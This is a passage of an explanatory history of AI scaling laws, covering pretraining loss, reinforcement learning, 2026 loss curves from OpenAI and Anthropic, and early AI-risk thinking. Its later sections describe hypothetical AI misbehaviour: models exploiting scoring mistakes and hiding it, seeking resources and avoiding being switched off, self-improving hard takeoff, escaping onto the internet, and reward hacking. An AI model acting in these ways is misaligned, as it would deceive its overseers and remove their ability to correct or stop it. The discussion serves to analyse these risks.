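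Results across many tests are more mixed. Akshita Bhagia, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI predicted the scores of two models from small training runs that used about 1 percent as much compute (*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, 2024). Their predictions came within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that only 39 percent of the tasks they re-examined followed a simple, predictable trend. On some of the others, performance got worse with scale or showed no trend.

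In 2024, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues explained why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from a model's overall loss. A model picks the right option if it assigns that option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. Pretraining makes the right answer more probable, but it can also make a tempting wrong answer more probable, and the overall loss gives almost no information about those few wrong options.

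Researchers can partly predict a model's abilities from its loss when tests for those abilities already exist and small models can sometimes pass them. They are much less able to predict abilities that nobody has yet measured. When OpenAI published losses for its whole line of models in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

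### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off and that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall." In December, Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computers keep getting faster but there is only one internet to learn from.

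The idea that pretraining was reaching its limits spread quickly beyond the laboratories. In January, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and warned that the AI laws then being written assumed otherwise. But the public evidence was limited, because hardly any released models had used much more training compute than GPT-4. The lack of big improvements therefore showed little about what more compute would do.

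OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model yet. Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, said that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers meant roughly ten times as much pretraining compute. He found the model a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to pinpoint. It cost 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, and many users thought it wasn't worth the price. OpenAI removed it from its API that July.

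OpenAI's own test results for GPT-4.5 look better than the model's reception would suggest. They compare it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

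GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, by 18 to 27 percentage points. The extra pretraining helped most on tasks that require knowledge. GPT-4.5 looked like a failure because a much cheaper model was far ahead of it in mathematics. That comparison is good evidence that developers had found something better to spend their money on, but it does little to show that returns to scale had stopped.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

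Developers have also trained models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning and gives an answer. If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the parameters to make that kind of attempt more likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns to try different approaches and check its own work. It also learns to make use of extra time, so developers can get better answers by letting it write more.

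OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It solved 74 percent of the AIME problems with one attempt each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of compute, one for the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other for the compute used in answering each problem. People who believed in scale saw these as two new scaling curves.

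The Chinese company DeepSeek gave clearer evidence in January 2025, because it published what happened during training. It applied reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of reasoning, to a base model (a model that has had only pretraining). Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The pretraining was the same throughout, so the added training must have caused the gain, although much of the gain may have come from drawing out what the base model could already sometimes do.

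Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four broader measures and found that progress also sped up on three of them around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, a programming test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. It also warns that more thinking time and heavier reinforcement learning arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

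One of the most widely used measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that the change came from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models began to rise faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. Many people attributed that second change to AI agents helping with AI research. nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. The data are sparse, but if nostalgebraist is right, each company had a single speed-up from the same cause, and the frontier is not accelerating repeatedly.

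### How expensive is this kind of scaling?

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, argued in several essays in 2025 that these gains would soon become too expensive. Like LeCun in 2016, he started with how little information a reward carries. On a long task, a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive at most one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning therefore gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

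Ord then compared the slopes of OpenAI's two graphs for o1. Thinking for 100 times as long raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. Based on the other graph, the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. Others had estimated that thinking for 1,000 times as long helped roughly as much as using 100 times as much pretraining compute, the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Since reinforcement learning needed about twice as many factors of ten as thinking did, Ord concluded that matching the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

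On this account, developers hadn't noticed the cost because they had spent almost nothing on reinforcement learning at first. If reinforcement learning costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by about 9 percent. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025 and that the cheap gains were therefore nearly over.

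There are several good replies to Ord. A bit of reward may be far more useful than a bit of pretraining data, because it bears directly on whether the model can do the task, while most of what a model learns from a web page is irrelevant to that task. DeepSeek's result would otherwise be hard to explain. The graphs for o1 also had no numbers on their compute axes and covered only one early method on one test. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods, and found that some learn faster and some reach a higher ceiling. A slope measured on one method is therefore weak evidence about another. But their curves flattened toward a ceiling, unlike the long power laws of pretraining, which partly supports Ord.

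Ord's claim that much of the recent progress came from longer thinking raises a separate worry, because users pay for that thinking every time. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A reader commenting on the article suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If the cost grows more slowly, longer thinking alone doesn't explain the progress.

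The end that Ord expected has not come so far. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that ability kept rising among open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026, even between models with the same pretraining loss. Ord may still be right that reinforcement learning was getting expensive. That would give developers a reason to return to pretraining, as OpenAI did in 2026.

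### OpenAI publishes its losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Outsiders had wanted these figures for years. Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Sutskever and Radford believed something close to this before GPT-3, and Pachocki now had a decade of results to support it.

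According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and recent models have gone below 0.8 on the same code. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 isn't comparable, because it was measured on ordinary text, which is less predictable than code. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent (a geometric average), and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent.

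That looks like a small improvement, but Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on code began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. That forecast is based on little except the earlier pattern, since nobody has a formula that relates a model's loss on code to its ability to prove theorems.

Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. The blog concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. That is fair as a statement about ability, but pretraining may still have become more efficient in those years, with the gains going into lower prices instead of better models. GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4, and at its launch OpenAI charged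 a sixth as much per input token.

The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took this as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining had never stopped working and had only become boring. The later points refute the strongest version of the 2024 claim, that more pretraining would bring no further gains. But Raschka also asked for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's graph has only dates on that axis, so it can't be used to test a scaling law, and a fall in loss could come from a bigger run, better data or a better method.

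### Why did the loss fall seven times faster?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the series two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026). The analysis fitted two joined straight lines to the series, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

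Part of the change could be an artefact, as Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. Ord also noted that recent models train more heavily on code, so they might improve on this sample without improving as much elsewhere. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and a graph that doesn't correct for this would understate the progress between the two models.

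Ivanov's study gives some evidence on the objection about code. It measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the study's conclusions didn't depend on which one it used. That makes code a reasonable measure in general, though OpenAI's models could be an exception.

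The most convincing explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied everything it had learned in the meantime. Greg Brockman had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. The later models could follow quickly because OpenAI by then had much more computing power than its earlier runs used. gw criticised METR for leaving out this explanation and said that any alternative has to be more convincing.

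The numbers fit this account. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 within months, then barely changed until 2026. A single line through those years averages a short period of fast improvement with a long period of little change. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year, which is between two and three times the long-run average.

Anthropic's data support it too. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included a loss curve for the Claude models. Kaplan was lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own text and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. It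 said this might be partly because OpenAI's curve had been fairly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them. AI probably helped somewhat in 2026 as well. But *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineering about 1.6 times as fast and overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just one of several inputs. That effect is far too small to explain a sevenfold change, or even a twofold one.

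Neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows the speed-up in ability in early 2026 that might be expected if pretraining sped up so much. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note they described as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual work. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and improving this skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill in 2024 and 2025, and more from pretraining in 2026, leaving its overall pace fairly steady. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the fact to fit one company's history.

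### Ability without lower loss

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki includes figures that separate the two sources of progress. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives these figures for four OpenAI models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
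| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Ability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss stayed between 0.902 and 0.904. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year, so the gain equals about 16 months of progress. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

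OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before any reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably share a base model or have very similar ones, which would explain why their loss is constant. This makes the comparison more useful, because it is close to an experiment that holds pretraining fixed and adds the later training.

GPT-4.5 is the reverse case, since it had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. However, o3 had much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because, like GPT-4.5, it answers without long reasoning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum, because pretraining and reinforcement learning both raise ability and loss reflects only pretraining. This is also Kaplan's main reason for doubting Pachocki's proposal that laboratories use loss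 to limit how fast they advance.

Ivanov's study estimates how much of the improvement in open-weight models came from lower pretraining loss and how much from other sources. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the improvement (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75) therefore came from something other than lower pretraining loss. The formula fits well, but it was fitted to 19 models from an 18-month period, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

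### More compute or better algorithms?

Both pretraining and later training have had more compute and better methods, so the division between them doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly factor at about 3, and Dario Amodei guessed 4.

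To compare this with growth in compute, one can take logarithms, since the two multiply. If compute grows c-fold a year and algorithms improve a-fold, the algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute is

log a / (log a + log c)

Forethought cites estimates that compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year would account for 43 to 50 percent of overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share higher, at perhaps 60 or 80 percent. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that algorithms improve by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed, which would make their share 25 percent.

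That low figure points to a problem with the whole calculation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tested many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 on small models and could explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain that others had estimated. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Baidu's experiments had suggested that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper, but the transformer was an important exception. Such an improvement helps little when compute is limited, so its value can't be credited to the algorithm or to scale alone.

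The newest evidence suggests that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than most outsiders expected. According to Faisal, Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 scaling laws and a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so these models used less than five times as much compute as a model more than three years older. They also used less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training runs of 2025. With the methods of 2023, five times as much compute would have lowered the loss a little but would not have produced models that complete long software projects.

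This is a problem for the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that enlarging existing architectures is enough. GPT-4.5 was the closest thing to a test of it, because it mostly repeated the old recipe at a larger size. It was better, as the hypothesis predicts, but it cost far more than reinforcement learning on a smaller base model and achieved less. A defender can answer that reinforcement learning is an old, general method that started to work once the base models were good enough, and that nobody had to invent separate modules for planning or logic. DeepSeek's experiment fits that reply well. Supporters of the weak hypothesis thought that important algorithms were still missing, and the ones that arrived were simpler than most of them had expected.

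Compute still matters even when training runs get cheaper, because finding a better algorithm takes many experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* lists the compute for those experiments as an input alongside researchers' labour. A laboratory that trains its final model with 10²⁶ FLOP may have used much more working out how to train it. Sutskever's 2017 argument that progress depends on running big experiments quickly describes this process better than the 2020 picture of following a single curve by building ever larger models.

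## From belief in scale to fear of superhuman AI

Some of the earliest believers in scale were also among the first to fear its results. Legg and Amodei both expected machines to overtake people, and both thought that this could end very badly. Scaling curves supply only part of the argument for that fear. In full, it has five premises:

1. Loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute.
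2. Lower loss brings broader ability.
3. Developers can find the money, chips and data to continue.
4. Nothing stops the trend at human level.
5. Methods for making AI systems safe do not improve at the same rate.

If all five are true, developers will build systems more capable than people before they know how to make those systems reliably do what people want. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) comes closest to stating the whole argument.

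Scaling experiments support the first premise well, at least for a fixed training recipe and over the ranges researchers have tried. The second premise has mostly held up in hindsight, but nobody can tell from a loss curve which ability will come next.

The third premise is economic, because a scaling law predicts how much compute the next improvement needs but not whether anyone will pay for it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that there was plenty of room to spend more, since training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. It guessed that the compute used to train the largest models might grow a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, which roughly matches that growth rate.

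The curves provide no evidence against the fourth premise, but they don't directly support it either. No term in a scaling law represents human ability, and the irreducible loss depends on how unpredictable the text is, which has little to do with how clever its writers were. Better evidence comes from systems that have already surpassed people at some task. Chess programs overtook the best human players long ago, and AlphaGo Zero did the same at Go after days of training. Human level is therefore not a barrier in some fields, but it could still be one in others.

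No scaling law supports the fifth premise. In an essay, Anthropic argues for it by analogy with chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. People may likewise be unable to check the work of a system more able than they are. But in the same essay, Anthropic expects larger models to understand human values better and learn them more easily, so some safety methods should improve with scale. However, a model can know what people want without acting on it. There is no agreed measure of safety to plot against compute, so any comparison of the two rates is a judgement.

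To expect a catastrophe, one has to believe both that people will build powerful systems nobody can fully control and that these systems would do great harm. The usual argument for harm starts from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. A model might learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring and to hide that it does so. It might also acquire goals that it keeps pursuing outside training. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable enough model might seek resources and try to avoid being switched off. Each step is plausible, but researchers can't confirm any of them from a loss curve.

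### Yudkowsky and self-improving software

The fear of superhuman machines is much older than the scaling laws. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine more intelligent than any person. He reasoned that since designing machines takes intelligence, this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky built his early case on this loop. A program that could rewrite itself might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or hours, using computers it already had. This jump is called a hard takeoff. In a conversation with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn that GiveWell (2011) published, Holden Karnofsky treated a hard takeoff as a condition for the work of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, to be relevant at all. Karnofsky doubted that one would happen. He expected teams of people and computers to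 outdo unaided people before any computer did so alone, even at understanding intelligence.

Yudkowsky thought the danger would come from crossing a threshold that a smooth loss curve doesn't show, so he found the curve neither reassuring nor alarming. He and the safety researcher Paul Christiano argued about this online in November 2021. Gwern Branwen joined in with an imaginary interview of a forecaster who can extend the loss curve as far as anyone likes but doesn't know at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. Christiano replied that he was happy to bet on benchmarks, the jobs AI would do and what people would pay for it, and doubted that his opponents could predict any of these better than he could.

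Five years later, the evidence partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky and Branwen were right that loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. But no hard takeoff has occurred, and *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools have so far sped up AI progress only modestly. That fits Karnofsky's picture of people and machines improving AI together. It is weaker evidence about what will happen once machines can do all the work of improving AI, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

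### Legg's early warnings

Shane Legg connected the two lines of thought. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), studies mathematically ideal learning agents and ends with a discussion of the implications of superintelligent machines. He also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute. Legg told TIME that he often brought up the arrival of AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers".

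In the 2011 interview where he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, Legg named AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. When the interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the period within about a year of human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

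Legg expected the people who understood a human-level machine to scale it up well past human ability before it began the loop of self-improvement that Good described. That loop might be very fast, or it might turn out to be impossible. Legg's account is closer to what has happened since than a story of scaling or self-improvement alone.

In other answers, he said that making AI safe before anyone knew how it would work was a chicken-and-egg problem, and that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete system to study. He also feared that wider concern might backfire, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

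### Prosaic AI

In November 2016 Christiano, who was finishing a PhD in learning theory, offered a way around the chicken-and-egg problem. He wrote an essay on "prosaic" AI alignment, where alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. The essay asked what would happen if developers reached AGI with existing methods, without any deep new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10 percent. He wrote that one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data could do surprisingly well against approaches that required understanding how to think.

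If prosaic AGI was possible, researchers already knew roughly what it would look like and would learn little useful by waiting. A programmer in 2016 could write a reinforcement-learning system that might become superhuman with enough computing power, but nobody could write one that would pursue human values instead of some easily measured reward. Christiano's example was an automated company that maximises its profit. A weak one would enrich its shareholders and obey the law, but a very powerful one might also manipulate its customers and influence governments, and its owners might lose control of it. Developers could agree to deploy only restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

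He thought people would probably cope, but that the chance of disaster was far too high. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, believed that nobody could align a system built this way without understanding intelligence much more deeply. Yudkowsky argued that training for a goal produces something that mostly matches the goal but deviates from it in odd ways, and that these deviations could become disastrous in a very capable system. Christiano answered that if alignment was infeasible, people badly needed to know, because then only an agreement among developers could prevent a catastrophe.

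Christiano's case is strong because it requires only a modest probability that the strong scaling hypothesis is true, high enough to justify planning for it. MIRI hedged in the same way. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a new project for the case where AGI shares many qualities with existing machine learning.

### How safety research changed

Amodei and Christiano were also among the authors of a paper that presented safety to machine-learning researchers as a set of ordinary technical problems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five sources of accidents, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

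- It knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects).
- It shuts off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess (reward hacking).
- Its owner has no time to check every room it cleans (scalable supervision).
- It learns about electrical sockets by putting a wet mop in one (safe exploration).
- It uses habits from an office in a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

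None of these requires a superhuman machine, so researchers could work on them straight away.

In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others published a method for tackling the supervision problem, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. In tests on video games and simulated robots, people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the program did.

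People had little to express preferences about in games, so Amodei turned to language. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model capable of a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences." Anthropic says that scaling laws justified the expense of GPT-3, but that the team also wanted systems that could read and write because these would be easier to use for experiments about values. According to Filan (2021), Christiano later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team.

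Belief in scale also affected researchers' choice of methods. If the dangerous systems would be enlarged versions of existing ones, researchers could study today's models and track how their faults change with size. Anthropic planned to train harmful tendencies such as deception into models too small to do damage, measure how these tendencies vary with scale, and predict when they might appear in large models. Other methods work only on large models. In constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises its own answers against written principles and learns from the corrections, so it must be capable enough to judge an answer.

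RLHF also made language models much easier to sell. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, but training on human preferences makes it answer questions helpfully. Safety researchers have argued for years about whether RLHF counts as safety research. Anthropic says it does, since later methods were built on it. That is reasonable, but one could also say that later products were built on it.

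### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, combines the fear of superhuman AI with the bet on scale. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to AGI first. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Next Web (2018) reported the promise and remarked that many people still saw AGI as far-fetched science fiction.

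The same document says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence, and that this would take substantial resources. These commitments are in tension. A laboratory at the cutting edge gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and the promise to stop competing applies only near the end of the race, when the stakes are highest and an agreement would be hardest to negotiate. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to qualify.

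OpenAI replaced these principles in April 2026. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes the new position on competing with rivals as a 180-degree shift and counts two mentions of AGI, down from twelve. The promise was never clearly tested before then, because no developer announced that it had met the condition and asked the others to join it.

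### Holding back GPT-2

The Charter also predicted that safety concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less, and GPT-2 was the first test of that prediction. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the model as a direct scale-up of its predecessor and predicted that more compute and data would improve it further. It also warned that people could use such models to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version and withheld the training data and code.

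The scaling bet made this restraint hard to maintain. If GPT-2 was just a bigger version of a published design, anyone with enough computing power could reproduce it, and OpenAI admitted that some researchers could. It hoped to limit how many did and to give the field time to discuss the matter. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of anyone misusing GPT-2. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. But another group had trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector also caught only about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on.

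*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete GPT-2 model. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that this made withholding it pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI is a member, called the staged release a useful experiment. Both views have some merit, since the delay gained a few months at most but also got AI researchers to discuss publication rules while the model in question was still fairly harmless. The concern at this stage was much narrower than the fear of superhuman AI, because OpenAI was worried about what people would do with GPT-2 and nobody thought the model itself might escape control.

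According to Hao, Amodei saw a risk that larger models would be more dangerous, and concluded that OpenAI should build them as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He argued that a long lead would give the company time to make them safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 GPUs of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen was still considered a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually, but Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed him.

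### Why Anthropic's founders left

In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 founded Anthropic. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he gave two reasons. The group believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep getting better with more compute, with "almost no end to this". They also believed that scaling was not enough, because extra compute does not by itself give a model good values. These beliefs are the first and last premises of the argument. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes Amodei describing the plan in 2022 as a focused bet on "scaling plus safety".

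Amodei has given another reason. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he says he left because he no longer trusted the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but others made the main decisions about its release and about governance. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since someone who expects a technology to become enormously powerful will care a great deal about who controls it. Both come from the head of a rival company, years after he left.

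Tallinn, who had discussed the hard takeoff with Karnofsky ten years earlier, led Anthropic's first funding round. By then, some people who had become interested in AI through the idea of self-improving software were funding larger language models.

In *Core views*, Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade above 10 percent. It extrapolated from earlier models. GPT-3 used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and the best models of 2023 used perhaps 50 times as much as GPT-3. Anthropic argued that a further thousandfold increase should improve ability more than either of those increases had. It acknowledged that it was relying on intuition to judge how much ability additional compute would bring. It also noted that obstacles that had looked serious in 2019, such as logical reasoning and handling images, had since been overcome.

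Anthropic claimed much less about safety. It described three possible futures. In the first, existing methods nearly suffice. In the second, avoiding catastrophe takes a major scientific effort. In the third, the problem is unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. The third might look just like the first until the systems became very powerful, so Anthropic said it should assume the worst case was still possible until it had good evidence otherwise. Amodei told Fortune that he expected things to go really well, with perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that they would go wrong. That figure, like Legg's range, is a personal judgement, not based on any measurement.

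### Doubts about the danger

Marcus and LeCun doubted the second premise, and recent systems have made that position much harder to hold. Other critics accept that AI may become very capable but question whether that would make it dangerous. Many of the older arguments show that a disaster is possible and then treat it as likely. Many also describe a machine that single-mindedly maximises a reward, whereas a language model learns mostly by predicting text and need not have any overriding goal. This last objection was strong when GPT-3 came out but has weakened since 2024, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for long tasks, the kind of training that worried Christiano.

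Some critics object to talk of superhuman AI. The journalist Brian Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that OpenAI long had no business model and instead offered partners and investors the pursuit of AGI. This is a good reason to discount a company's predictions about its own products. But commercial motives can't explain all of the fear, since Legg and Christiano were writing about the danger before there was anything to sell.

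Timnit Gebru and colleagues opposed scaling for different reasons. In a 2021 paper they asked "How big is too big?" and pointed to harms that large language models were already causing, such as their use of energy and the prejudices they pick up from web text. Their argument does not depend on any of the five premises, and it led them to question building bigger models at all, which few believers in superhuman AI had done by then. Gebru's job at Google ended in a dispute over the paper.

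### Did the worriers speed things up?

One criticism of safety-minded believers in scale is that they helped create the race they feared. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, who all later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed any reader how to make better models. They then helped build GPT-3, which showed that the method worked. RLHF made such models suitable for customers, and Anthropic added another competitor. On this view, people who wanted more time for safety should have refused to scale, or at least kept their findings quiet.

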